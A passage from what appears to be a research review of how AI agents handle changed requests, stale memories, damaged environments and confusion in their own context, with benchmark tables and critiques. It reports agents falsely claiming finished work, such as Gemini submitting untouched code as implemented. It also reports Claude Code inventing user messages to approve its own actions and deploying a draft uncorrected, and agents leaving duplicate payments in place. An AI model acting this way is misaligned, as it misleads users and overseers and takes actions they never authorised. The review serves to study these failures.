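Tack and colleagues also tested whether GPT-5.1 knew what the user currently wanted, by asking it after each message and having another model grade the reply. It was right 98% of the time after two late details, 96% after two corrections and 82% after two switches, so it sometimes lost track of the task itself. But knowing the current request was not enough to restore full performance. When the harness restated the request in full at every turn, GPT-5.5's score on database queries with task switches rose from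 65% to 75%, still below the 80% it scored when it received the problem in one message.

*When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result on a second benchmark of changing requests. Average scores fell from 0.48 to 0.38 as conversations contained more requirements that the user had replaced or withdrawn. On another set of tasks, keeping a list of the requirements that still applied raised the average from 0.37 to 0.47. For the booking agent, such a list would hold "Saturday, five guests" and drop "Friday" as soon as the user changed the date.

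### Remarks that silently overturn earlier facts

Users don't always announce a change. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who enjoys cycling to work and asks an assistant for advice on gear. Months later, the user mentions having broken a leg playing basketball. The assistant should infer that the user can't cycle for now, even though the user never says so.

Their benchmark has 400 such scenarios, buried in up to 150,000 tokens (word fragments) of unrelated chat. In half of them, both remarks concern the same fact, as when a user who lives in Seattle later sets up utilities for a new flat in Portland. In the other half, the new remark changes one fact and thereby undermines another, as with the broken leg. Chao and colleagues asked three questions about each scenario, for a total of 1,200:

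- **Direct question:** does the user still cycle to work?
- **False premise:** since the user cycles every day, can you write a maintenance plan for the bike?
- **Ordinary request:** can you suggest a commute plan for this week?

The table gives the percentage of acceptable answers. In each pair, the first figure is for changes to the same fact and the second for changes with indirect consequences.

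| System | Direct question | False premise | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 / 69 | 30 / 14 | 71 / 55 | 55 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76 / 42 | 4 / 4 | 39 / 23 | 31 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41 / 25 | 2 / 2 | 42 / 24 | 22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 / 9 | 2 / 2 | 29 / 17 | 16 |
| GPT-4o mini | 30 / 10 | 0 / 0 | 11 / 2 | 9 |
| GPT-4o mini with LightMem | 53 / 22 | 1 / 1 | 24 / 8 | 18 |
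| GPT-4o mini with CUPMem | 91 / 89 | 78 / 75 | 32 / 43 | 68 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro usually identified a fact as out of date when asked about it directly, but mostly accepted the same fact when the question was worded as if it were still true. Some of this acceptance may be reasonable deference to the user. If someone with a recently broken leg says they cycle every day, that statement is newer evidence than the injury, and they may have recovered. The safest reply would ask about the leg before writing the plan. The ordinary request avoids this difficulty because its wording doesn't imply that the outdated fact is true, and most systems did badly on it too.

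LightMem and CUPMem are programs that store what the user has said and retrieve it later. LightMem retrieved the new remark for 78% of the direct questions, but the model still got 56% of those wrong. On questions with false premises, the model failed 99% of the time even when it had the new remark. The outdated memory was usually still there too. When a new remark came in, LightMem found the memory that the remark contradicted in 61% of cases but marked only 3% of those memories for updating.

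Chao and colleagues built CUPMem, which decides which older memories to keep, replace or retire when a new remark arrives. This helped a lot with the first two questions but much less with ordinary requests, where Gemini 3.1 Pro did better without any memory program. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite graded all the answers, including its own, and its grades matched human judgements 96% of the time.

### Finding the turn that went wrong

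Once a conversation has clearly failed, an assistant could throw away everything it has understood so far or try to find the mistake. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) presents Loci, a method for finding the mistake. Loci treats the assistant's understanding as a list of notes, each ruling out some things the user might want. If the user says "not before 6 p.m." and the assistant notes "before 6 p.m.", that note rules out the right flight, and every later proposal will be wrong.

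When the user rejects a proposal, Loci gives each remaining option x a weight. It starts from the option's prior probability and multiplies it by ρ for every note the option fits and by (1 − ρ)·q for every note it violates. Here ρ is the assumed reliability of a note, and q reflects how likely a misunderstanding would be to produce that particular note. Scaling the weights to add up to 1 gives a probability b(x). The probability that note i is wrong is then

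c_i = Σ b(x), summed over the options that note i rules out

Suppose the booking agent has noted "Saturday", "terrace" and "before seven", and the user rejects the only table that fits. Three other tables are free. Two are on the terrace on Saturday, at eight and at nine, and one is indoors on Sunday at six. Assume all three are equally likely at the start, with ρ = 0.9 and, for simplicity, q = 1. Each Saturday table violates one note and gets a weight of 0.9 · 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.081. The Sunday table violates two and gets 0.9 · 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.009. The probability that "before seven" is wrong is therefore 0.162 / 0.171, or 95%, compared with 5% for each of the other notes.

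The program then deletes a note that is very likely to be wrong, asks the user about one that is only suspicious, and otherwise continues. Morosini and colleagues counted how many more questions, checks and wrong guesses the assistant needed after its first failure.

| Method | Twenty questions, inserted errors | Twenty questions, natural errors | Hotel and restaurant requests, inserted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
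| Start again from nothing | 63.8 | 41.8 | 3.2 |
| Check the notes, latest first | 13.8 | 20.2 | 3.5 |
| Loci | 10.0 | 8.1 | 2.6 |

Restarting took a great many extra questions in twenty questions, because the assistant had to ask everything again and could make new mistakes on the way. It was nearly as good as Loci for the hotel and restaurant requests, where a few questions recovered everything. These results are compatible with the advice of Laban and colleagues, who want the user's statements carried over into the new conversation, because Morosini and colleagues' restart kept only the fact that the rejected guess was wrong. Discarding the assistant's interpretations while keeping what the user said seems to help.

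With natural errors, Loci also needed 41% fewer interactions than the same procedure did when the assistant's own model picked out the suspicious notes. That model was Llama 3.1 8B, which is small and old, so a current model might pick them out better.

None of this tests whether the assistant would notice a problem by itself, since the user's rejection reveals it. Loci also needs a complete list of everything the user might want, and it assumes that the user's goal stays the same. If the user had changed their mind about the terrace, Loci would search for a misunderstanding that never happened.

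### Prompting an agent to recover

A harness can tell the agent what has gone wrong instead of editing the agent's notes. Kim, Nam and colleagues (2026) did this with Reasoning Inception, or ReIn. A second model reads the conversation and, if it detects a known type of problem, writes a short diagnosis and a recovery plan. The harness inserts both into the agent's context as a step of the agent's own reasoning, without changing the agent's instructions.

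Kim and colleagues adapted 98 airline and shop tasks from τ-bench. Every conversation began with three fixed messages: a faulty request, a mistaken reply from the agent and a follow-up from the user. In one conversation, the user asks for help upgrading a New York to Chicago reservation. The agent assumes this means business class, and the user answers only, "That's not what I meant." Other users asked for things the agent couldn't do, such as choosing a seat. The agents ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which are both old models now.

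Without ReIn, agents succeeded in almost none of the ambiguous cases and about 20% of the unsupported ones. ReIn raised both success rates considerably, and it worked better than adding the same recovery instructions to the agent's main prompt. It also helped with two kinds of problem that the second model's instructions didn't mention.

But the near-zero baseline is misleading. To pass an ambiguous case, the agent had to complete the user's task and file an internal report about the misunderstanding, using a tool that Kim and colleagues had added. τ-bench's original instructions contain nothing about such reports. An agent that asked what the user meant and then did it, but filed no report, would fail. In one example, the user made contradictory requests about exchanging a keyboard, and the agent asked questions to try to resolve the contradiction. Kim and colleagues list this as a failure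 because the agent filed no report.

With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the second model, ReIn flagged a problem in 96% to 100% of the faulty conversations. Yet in three repeated runs on 27 ambiguous airline requests, the agent succeeded only 19%, 26% and 26% of the time, so detection wasn't the main obstacle. The detection rate doesn't measure false alarms, because every one of these conversations contained a problem. But when Kim and colleagues let ReIn intervene at any point in the airline conversations, success improved further in most categories, so false alarms can't have done much harm there.

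The form of the recovery plan also affected the success rate, which was 0% when the plan called for the agent to begin its reply with an apology instead of using a tool. Kim and colleagues think that the agent gave the inserted text less authority than its main instructions, and that attaching the plan to an official tool avoided this problem.

### What simulated users distort

Nearly all these conversations use a simulated user, which makes them easy to repeat but changes what they measure. Laban and colleagues argue that their simulation understates the problem, because their simulated user always supplies everything needed, never gives up and never misunderstands the model. They checked several hundred conversations by hand and found that the simulator or the grading software made a mistake in fewer than 5%, and put the tested model at a disadvantage in fewer than 2%.

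But a cooperative simulator can also make recovery harder. A person who reads "assuming Jay makes ten snowballs an hour" would probably object immediately. The simulated user instead reveals the next piece of the instruction, which may be about something else. In most of Tack and colleagues' tests, the user follows a prewritten script, so a model that asks a sensible question may get no answer. Agents that are good at asking questions could therefore score too low under both designs.

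Real users also abandon conversations. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) took 735 real conversations that users had abandoned after eight exchanges, and asked models to predict at each point whether the user would continue. GPT-5.4 predicted that the user would leave at some point in only 26% of the conversations, and Gemini 3 Flash in 59%. Gemini 3 Flash predicted the right moment only 11% of the time. If simulated users also leave too rarely, a test will count recoveries that a real customer would not have waited for.

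Making the simulator less patient can overcorrect. Jeong and colleagues altered the internal activity of a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, to make it behave more like a user. This raised its predicted departures from 48% to 67%, but at the strongest setting it often had the user leave after the first exchange. An easier precaution is to report how many turns each recovery took, so readers can discount those that took too long.

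### A wrong answer or a missing question?

When the user in Laban and colleagues' test asks how long it will be before Jay is ready, the model doesn't yet have enough information to answer. A model that guesses has arguably made no error about the conversation, since nothing the user has said contradicts the guess, and may only have failed to ask. Liu, Zhu and colleagues take roughly this view in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026). They attribute the drop in performance to a communication breakdown between user and model rather than a lack of ability. Models score high when the same information arrives in one message, which supports this explanation.

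That defence works for the first answer but not for the last. By the end of the conversation the user has supplied every fact, and there is nothing left to ask. If the model still relies on its early guess, it is out of sync with what the user said. Laban and colleagues suspect that long replies contribute to this, because they contain more assumptions, which the model may later mistake for the user's requirements. (Whether models can tell their own earlier words from someone else's is a separate question, with its own tests.)

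A tester can separate the two failures by comparing each answer with what the user had said up to that point. If the agent states an assumption and drops it on learning otherwise, the user loses only a little time. If the agent keeps the assumption after the user contradicts it, it has failed to recover. The harm from a wrong guess also depends on what the agent does next. If the booking agent guesses that the user wants the terrace and says so, the user can correct it in a few words. But it should ask for the date, not guess it, before writing to five guests.

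## Tests in which the environment has changed or been damaged

A colleague may have changed the files or desktop programs an agent is working with, or an earlier mistake may have damaged them. Three benchmarks cover these situations. In SyncBench, a coding agent repairs a project that has changed without the agent's knowledge. In Recovery-Bench, an agent takes over from another that failed. In RETRACE, an agent that operates a computer has to undo a mistake.

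### Code that colleagues have changed

Guo and colleagues built SyncBench to test their definition of being out of sync. They used 21 popular Python projects from GitHub, a site that stores code together with the history of its changes, and made each case as follows:

1. Take a function that has automated tests, and treat its current version as correct.
2. Go back through its history to an older version that fails today's tests.
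3. Put the older version into the otherwise current project.
4. Ask the agent to repair the project.

In half of the evaluated cases, the outdated function is the one under test. In the other half, it is a function that the tested code imports, so the agent has to trace the failure to another part of the project. Suppose colleagues have changed a booking program so that every date includes a time zone, and the function under test writes confirmations. In the easier case, that function still expects dates without a time zone. In the harder case, it has been updated, but the function it imports to read dates from the database still returns them without a time zone.

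The method produced 24,332 cases, of which 8,461 passed quality checks. To limit costs, Guo and colleagues ran the models on 300. An agent had 30 turns, and in each it could explore the project, propose a repair or, in one version of the test, ask a colleague. Another language model played the colleague and was given a description of what had changed and how to fix it. A repair counted only if every test gave the same result as it did with the correct code. The table shows the percentage of cases repaired.

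| Model | Outdated function, alone | Outdated function, colleague available | Outdated import, alone | Outdated import, colleague available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25 | 29 | 31 | 39 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19 | 22 | 14 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 9 | 9 | 6 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 7 | 10 | 1 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 5 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

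The agents rarely asked for help. Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked most often, in 4.86% of its turns, and gained most from having a colleague (5.5 points over all cases). DeepSeek-V2.5 asked least, in 1.21% of turns, and gained 0.3 points. Guo and colleagues conclude that the models were unwilling to collaborate, but their measure exaggerates the problem because it counts turns. An agent that asks one question in a 20-turn run scores only 5%, yet one good question could be enough when the colleague knows the whole answer. Asking more often also may not explain the larger gain, because a stronger model may both ask more and make better use of the answers.

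They also report that agents that asked more high-quality questions did better. This finding is nearly circular, because they rated a question as high quality if it led to recovery. In a separate, more informative experiment, GPT-4o mini succeeded in 86% of cases when given full written instructions for each repair, compared with 4% without them. The model could carry out most of the repairs but could rarely work out what they were.

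These models are now two years old. SyncBench also doesn't test whether an agent can abandon an outdated understanding of the project, because the agent starts work after the change. Two newer benchmarks change the project while the agent is working.

*SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) had a simulated user edit the code as the agent reached it, with a message announcing the edit. The edits were small and plausible but wrong, and even the official solution failed its tests with one of them in place. On 200 real bug reports, the share of bugs fixed fell by an average of 7.7 percentage points across nine models. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each fell by less than 2 points, while Qwen3-Coder-480B fell by 16.5. Harmless edits had almost no effect, so interruption alone doesn't explain the drop.

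Tan and colleagues then examined the failures on bugs that a model had fixed when undisturbed. In 63% of them, the user's conflicting code was still active at the end. Some of these agents may have noticed the conflict and deferred to the user's message, rather than missed it. But deference can't be the whole explanation, because MiniMax M2.7 still lost 9.5 points when the code changed silently, though GPT-5.5 lost only 1.

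*SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li et al., 2026) tested a wider range of changes, including new requirements, expired sessions and outdated evidence. As in the refresh experiments, it split each run into two branches and made a change in only one. All 17 systems did worse after the change. GPT-6 Astra's success rate fell from 67% to 25%, Claude Fable 5.1's from 62% to 18% and Claude Opus 5's from 54% to 16%. When the change made earlier evidence out of date, no system succeeded in both branches of any run.

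Part of this drop comes from stricter marking, since the changed branch had to pass extra checks. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol's code passed the original tests, but the run failed partly because the agent had not looked at the current evidence again after its last edit. The extra checks can also reveal real damage. In a task on the web framework Django, a colleague added a new feature partway through. GPT-5.6 Sol used the feature at first, then removed it from the code while fixing the original bug. All 39 original tests still passed.

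### Environments that failed runs left behind

Letta's *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025) describes a simple way to obtain damaged environments. A weak model, GPT-4o mini, attempts the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench. The testers keep only the failed runs, then give each task to another agent, which starts in the environment the failed run left behind. That environment might contain a broken function or a patch that GPT-4o mini applied incorrectly. The agent succeeds if it completes the original task.

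On the ordinary version of Terminal-Bench, the models scored 26.3% on average. On Recovery-Bench, they scored 11.2%. Letta also varied what the new agent knew about the failed run:

- **Environment only:** the agent sees the damaged environment and nothing else. This already lowered success considerably.
- **Environment and summary:** the agent also reads a summary of the earlier actions. Success fell further.
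- **Environment and full history:** the agent reads every earlier action. This was the worst setting.

So knowing exactly what had gone wrong made agents less likely to fix it. Letta calls this context pollution, meaning that the failed attempt distracts or misleads the agent that reads it. (Whether removing mistakes from an agent's own history helps is a question for a later section.)

The ranking of the models changed too. Claude 4 Sonnet came first on the ordinary tasks, with 34.8%, but third on Recovery-Bench, where GPT-5 came first despite scoring only 20.2% on the ordinary tasks. *Recovery-Bench* (2025), the workshop paper on the benchmark, concludes that resilience to context pollution is a separate ability.

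That explanation is plausible, but these results support it only weakly. There were only five models with low scores, so chance could have changed their order. The two averages may not be comparable, because Recovery-Bench contains only tasks that GPT-4o mini failed, which are probably harder than the rest. Letta also has a commercial interest in the conclusion, since it builds systems that manage what agents keep in their context.

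A later benchmark, *SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), deals with the difference in difficulty by giving each agent the same tasks from a clean start and from an earlier agent's failed attempt. It includes only attempts that the earlier agent had submitted as complete but that hidden tests showed to be faulty. The work looked finished, and in the typical programming case it already passed 98% of the tests. The new agent received the original request and the inherited files, with no history and no hint that anything was wrong. The table gives success rates in per cent, first from a clean start and then from the inherited work. The programming tasks come from a benchmark called DeepSWE.

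| Model | Programming tasks | Command-line tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 66 → 34 | 71 → 37 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 51 → 31 | 33 → 13 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 72 → 20 | 48 → 14 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 69 → 15 | 38 → 14 |
| Kimi K2.8 Preview | 58 → 13 | 43 → 21 |

The ranking changed here as well. On the programming tasks, Gemini and GLM were the top two models when they started clean but third and fourth when they started with inherited work.

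Li and colleagues attribute most of the drop to what they call acceptance bias, in which agents infer what is left to do from the inherited work instead of checking that work against the request. In one task, the inherited code failed 11 hidden tests, all of which Gemini 3.8 Flash could pass from a clean start. Gemini inspected the inherited changes and ran the project's own tests, which passed. It then submitted the work without editing any files, writing, "I have implemented the requested encryption package." The official solution changes a file that neither agent had touched.

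The programming runs show the same pattern. In 40% to 48% of runs from a clean start, agents edited the files that the earlier agent had wrongly left alone, but they did so in only 7% to 15% of runs with inherited work. For three of the models, runs that kept more of the inherited code than usual succeeded 14 to 23 percentage points less often. GPT-6 Sol identified the defect and tried to repair it in 11 of 30 failed runs that Li and colleagues examined, whereas three other models each did so in at most two.

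Some of this acceptance may be reasonable. An agent that finds unexplained changes in a project can't tell whether a failed agent or the user made them, and most users would object if it threw out their work. But the agent should still compare the work with the request before submitting it.

### Returning a computer to an earlier state

*Lost in Recovery* introduces RETRACE, which has a stricter standard: the agent must put the computer back as it was before the mistake. The tasks come from OSWorld, which uses ordinary desktop programs on Linux, and WindowsAgentArena, its Windows counterpart. In one OSWorld task, the agent must align a text box to the right on slide 3 of a presentation, to the centre on slide 4 and to the left on slide 5.

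A test case works like this:

1. The model completes the task, and the testers save its actions.
2. They replay those actions three times. If any replay fails, they discard the run, because its outcome depends partly on chance.
3. They choose a point partway through as the target, such as the moment when the text on slide 3 is selected.
4. They replay the run up to the target. The same model then has instructions to go off course, usually for one step in the short version of the test or five in the long one. The testers keep the case only if the task's own check now fails.
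5. The agent gets a limited number of steps to return to the target.
6. From wherever it ends up, the testers replay the rest of the original actions.

The state counts as restored only if the replay completes the task and the screen almost exactly matches the target. In symbols, R = R_TC · R_O, where R_TC is 1 if the replay succeeds, R_O is 1 if the screenshots match, and each is otherwise 0.

Matching screenshots alone aren't enough because a computer's state is only partly visible. An agent could change a setting in a hidden configuration file, close the window and leave a screen identical to the target. The replay will fail if a later step depends on that setting, but it reveals only damage that affects the task. If the agent overwrote an unrelated file while it was off course, the slides would still come out right and the screen could match, but the user's file would be lost. Comparing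 all the files before and after, as Agent-Diff does with database records, would catch this.

To validate the criterion, the researchers asked 12 people to judge cases where RETRACE disagreed with another method. Each comparison included 50 cases.

| Alternative method | Share of disagreements in which people sided with RETRACE (%) |
|---|---|
| Replay without the screenshot check | 82 |
| Screenshot check without the replay | 63 |
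| GPT-5.4 as judge | 54 |

The result against GPT-5.4 is close to an even split. Human judgments were also a weak standard for this purpose. The annotators' guidelines were to rely mainly on visual similarity, which favours the screenshot check, and they couldn't inspect hidden files. Pairs of annotators agreed 82% of the time, but agreement was only moderate after correcting for chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.45). The study therefore supports combining the two checks, but it can't show how well the replay detects hidden changes.

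In the basic test, the agent continued the task from the error without being told to go back. The table shows how often, in per cent, it restored the target state on OSWorld, by the number of steps allowed.

| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27 | 13 | 9 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 18 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 7 | 8 | 12 | 8 |
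| EvoCUA-32B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

*Lost in Recovery* interprets these low rates as a failure to recover. I think they mostly reflect the criterion, which required agents to return to an earlier state. Nobody had told the agents to do that, and a sensible agent would often correct the mistake and carry on towards the goal. An agent that fixed the slide and moved on to the next one would count as a failure. The more steps such an agent takes, the further it gets from the earlier state, which would explain why the best three models did worse with more steps.

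In the fairer test of ability, the agent received an explicit instruction to go back and a screenshot of the target. This raised the restoration rate by about 18 points on average across the two benchmarks. The general-purpose models (Claude, GPT-5.4 and Qwen) improved most. EvoCUA-32B, trained specifically to operate computers, still restored at most 4% of OSWorld states after a one-step error, across several settings. The paper suggests that training on successful runs, which only move forward, may weaken the ability to go back. This may be true, but the evidence comes from two specialised models that differ from the others in many ways.

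### When a failed recovery does damage

RETRACE also tested whether such recovery steps help an agent finish its task. While the agent worked, a second model watched for errors and chose a state to return to. The agent's own model then had ten steps to restore that state before the agent resumed. The table shows success rates on OSWorld as percentages.

| Model | Without recovery steps | With recovery steps |
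|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3 | 71.8 |
| EvoCUA-32B | 54.9 | 51.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.8 | 41.6 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 17.3 | 15.7 |

These are averages of two runs, and the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Qwen3.5-9B also improved in a separate set of three runs, by 0.8 to 4.9 points depending on how much history the recovery prompt contained. EvoCUA-32B did worse as the harness allowed more recovery attempts, probably because each failed attempt moved it further off course.

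The harness may have made the failures worse. After each recovery attempt, it cut the agent's history back to the target state and told the agent that the environment had been recovered. If the attempt had failed, this message was false and created a new mismatch between the agent's information and the environment. In the slide task, the recovery left the mouse pointer over the alignment button, and the agent immediately clicked it without selecting the text. *Lost in Recovery* attributes this to the agent fixating on the button, but an agent that believed the text was already selected might well have done the same. A harness should at least check that the state has been restored before telling the agent that it has.

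### Correcting a belief, finishing the task and undoing the damage

Suppose the booking agent means to move a table from Friday to Saturday but moves it to Sunday. By the definition of Guo and colleagues, it has recovered once it knows that the table is booked for Sunday. By Recovery-Bench's scoring, it has recovered once the table is booked for Saturday, whichever way it got there. To satisfy RETRACE, it must first put the booking back to Friday. Moving it straight from Sunday to Saturday would fail the screenshot check, though the user would be perfectly happy. (In practice, SyncBench scores the repaired code, so it is closer to Recovery-Bench than its definition suggests.)

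An agent can finish its task and still leave damage behind. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) collected mistakes that agents had made on their own in three tool-use benchmarks, then restarted other agents from the state just after each mistake. They scored whether the agent repaired the mistake separately from whether it completed the task. In AppWorld, 84 of the restarted runs passed the original task check, but 40 of those left the mistake in place, including some where a duplicate payment remained.

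An agent can also correct a mistake without meeting a test's other requirements. When given a written repair plan, Llama 3.3 70B corrected 26% of the mistakes in τ²-bench but never went on to meet all the other requirements, which included finishing the task and telling the user about the mistake. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, met every requirement in 16% of its runs without help and 27% with a plan.

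Those rates include mistakes that may be impossible to repair. Before testing any agent, Dokme and colleagues tried to determine whether each of the 129 mistakes could be repaired. They found a working repair for 57, proved from the environment's code that 15 were irreparable, and could not settle the other 57. GPT-6.1 Sol's rate with a plan was 54% on the mistakes with a known repair. All recovery tests should distinguish repairable mistakes from irreparable ones, because otherwise mistakes that no agent could repair lower an agent's score.

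### When to start again from scratch

Restarting makes sense when a fresh run, with the time and money that remain, is more likely to succeed than the current one. It also removes the failed attempt from the agent's context. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) models this benefit. Let p₀ be the chance that a clean attempt succeeds, and p₁ the lower chance when a failed attempt is still in the context. Over K attempts, the chance of at least one success is

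clean restarts: 1 − (1 − p₀)^K

retries in the same context: 1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)^(K−1)

With the paper's figures for a set of programming tasks (p₀ = 76%, p₁ = 11%, K = 3), the formula predicts a success rate of 99% for clean restarts and 81% for retries. It treats attempts as independent, which overestimates success because a model that fails a hard task once will probably fail it again. It also assumes that restarting uses no time or other resources.

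For the inherited code in SWE-Residual, restarting was easy, because the agent could have discarded the changes and gone back to the original project. No agent ever did. Yet GLM-5.3 Flash solved 69% of the programming tasks from a clean start and only 15% from the faulty work. If we assume that it would always succeed when the inherited work was already correct, then discarding the work would be the better policy unless more than about 63% of inherited work is correct:

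(0.69 − 0.15) / (1 − 0.15) ≈ 0.63

For GPT-6 Sol, the threshold is about 48%. These figures are rough and don't account for the effort of redoing the work, but they suggest that agents should be much more willing to start again when they have reason to doubt what they inherited.

Knowing when to restart one's own run is harder. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) estimates that restarting at the best moment would raise expected success on a set of tasks from 44% to 57%. This gain is an upper limit because it assumes that runs that would have succeeded are never restarted. Success fell by 7 percentage points when GPT-6 Astra chose the moment, and by the same amount under a fixed rule of restarting at step 10. The newest judges would have restarted 8 of the 10 successful runs in the test.

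Going back part of the way can be better than either option, if something can restore the earlier state perfectly. RETRACE resumed 83 failed OSWorld runs by EvoCUA-32B from several earlier points, with up to five attempts from each point. Resuming from just before the error beat starting over, with the largest advantage when only one or two attempts were allowed. However, the earlier points were restored by resetting the computer and replaying the saved actions, so the experiment shows the benefit of a perfect restoration, which agents rarely achieve.

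Resets are often impossible outside a test, because nobody can reset a public website or other people's inboxes, and some actions are final as soon as they happen. Dokme and colleagues examined 30 runs step by step. In nine of them, they could identify the exact step at which recovery became impossible, and each time it was the mistake itself. In another 14, the mistake could still be repaired when the run ended.

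Restoring only the agent's side can be worse than doing nothing. If the booking agent goes back to a checkpoint from before it wrote to the guests, its record no longer shows the messages, but the guests still have them. *Safe to Resume?* (2026), a security study of five agent frameworks, identifies unrecorded outside effects as one way such rollbacks fail, and demonstrates a double payment. A unique key on each request doesn't always prevent repeated actions. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points out that a restored agent may write its request slightly differently, so the server treats it as new. After a restart, the booking agent therefore needs to check its outbox as well as the restaurant's database.

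## Whether models can detect errors in their own context

An agent checks its outbox or a database only when something prompts it to. A harness can schedule these checks, but otherwise the model has to detect that its record is false, incomplete or attributed to the wrong speaker.

### Agents that took their own words for the user's

*The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code* (Dwyer, 2026) reports two incidents with Anthropic's coding agent. In the first, Dwyer asked for the five worst errors in a draft article. The agent listed five typos, then wrote, "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy," and published the uncorrected draft. When Dwyer asked whether it had done that, it replied, "Ha, no that was your message!" In the second, the agent asked whether to repeat an incomplete search for cheap flights. It answered its own question with "That's enough, thanks!"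 and, still writing as Dwyer, promised to check the missing routes by hand.

*Claude mixes up who said what* (Dwyer, 2026), a follow-up three months later, adds cases from other users. One agent wrote "Tear down the H100 too", an order to shut down a machine with an expensive AI chip, and then attributed the order to the user. Another asked whether it should commit its progress and then treated its own question as the user's approval.

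In a transcript that another user posted, the agent asked whether to commit its changes, then wrote a "yes" and a second instruction on the user's behalf. The user interrupted to say they hadn't typed any of it. The agent then agreed that the message wasn't the user's and dropped it. It recovered only because the user detected the error. Its reply is also weak evidence that the model could tell who had written what, since a model that simply deferred to the user would have answered the same way.

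### A mislabelled message or a misread one

Dwyer first blamed the harness, suspecting that it labelled the model's internal reasoning as messages from the user. But readers reported similar problems with other interfaces and models, including ChatGPT's website, often when a conversation was close to the model's input limit. A bug report on the forum of the coding program Cursor, *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript*, describes the same confusion in May 2026 with Claude Opus 4.7. One of the messages the user hadn't sent was in Chinese and meant "I choose B". These reports make it less likely that a fault in one harness is the only cause, but different harnesses can have similar faults.

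A developer can't answer the question from screenshots, because they show what the interface displays and not the labelled text that the harness sent to the model. The developer would need the raw logs of everything the model wrote and received.

| Where the words first appear | Their label when the harness sends them back | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| In the model's output | Model | The record is right, and the model misreads it |
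| In the model's output | User | The harness mislabels the words, and the model follows the label |
| In no output of the model | User | The harness or another program inserted a message |

In the second case, the model may still have made the first mistake by writing the user's side of the conversation. A tester could restart the run from a saved state with the label corrected. If the agent still attributed the words to the user, the wrong label couldn't be the whole cause.

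Harness faults can look just like model failures. Anthropic describes a fault in Claude Code that repeatedly dropped the model's earlier reasoning from its context. The agent kept working with less and less memory of why it had chosen its actions, and users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. Several human and automated code reviews had missed the fault, and an unrelated display change hid it in most sessions.

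Models can also mix up speakers when every label is correct, because they infer who is speaking partly from the style of the text (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, 2026). Xu (2026) tested an extreme case in *Mine or Yours?* by giving two copies of a small model different private priorities and letting one read the other's internal memory directly instead of exchanging messages. The receiving model could always retrieve a fact that only its partner had. But in about half of its answers it gave its partner's priority as its own, even though the text behind that memory named the owner. Rearranging the memory cut the rate to 5% for Qwen3-4B but only to 43% for Llama-3.1-8B. These rates don't carry over to agents that exchange labelled text, but the experiment shows that a model can recall a fact correctly and still lose track of whose it is.

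### Hits, false alarms and rare errors

A detector can catch every error by raising the alarm every time, so testers need to measure its mistakes in both directions:

- **Hit rate (h):** the share of faulty cases that the detector flags.
- **False-alarm rate (f):** the share of sound cases that it flags.
- **Balanced accuracy:** (h + 1 − f) / 2, the average of its success on faulty cases and on sound ones.

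Random guessing has a balanced accuracy of 50%, as does flagging everything or nothing. Claude Opus 4.6 correctly denied writing other models' coding messages, but it also denied writing most of its own, so its correct denials are weak evidence that it can tell the two apart.

Balanced accuracy doesn't show how far to trust an alarm, because that also depends on how common errors are. If b is the share of runs that are out of sync, the share of alarms that are correct is

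b·h / (b·h + (1 − b)·f)

Suppose 5% of runs are out of sync, and a detector has an 80% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate. Its balanced accuracy is 85%, but most of its alarms are false. In 1,000 runs, it flags 40 of the 50 that are out of sync and 95 of the 950 that aren't, so only 40 of its 135 alarms, or about 30%, are correct. In a test where half the runs are out of sync, 89% of its alarms would be correct. For half of its alarms to be correct when 5% of runs are out of sync, its false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 4%.

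Frequent checks make this harder. If an agent checks its record at each of 20 steps, and each check has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 18% of error-free runs will contain at least one false alarm. Some false alarms only lead the agent to ask the user a needless question, but even refreshing a correct observation can ruin a run that was going well.

### Asking a model whether it wrote something

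When researchers use prefills, they know which words the model didn't write, so they can check whether it identifies them correctly. Wang and colleagues, whose coding-run results showed how hidden formatting can reveal a prefill, also built a more controlled test. In this test, other people's words appear under the model's label, which is the reverse of Dwyer's problem.

1. GPT-5 wrote 1,527 questions about harmless preferences, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters.
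2. Each model answered seven wordings of every question. The researchers kept only the questions on which it made the same choice all seven times, which left between 346 and 673 per model.
3. They inserted text in the model's turn that argued for the option it hadn't chosen. In a comparison version, the text argued for the option it had.
4. The model continued from there.
5. They asked it whether anyone had inserted any of its earlier text. It had to answer at once, without reasoning.

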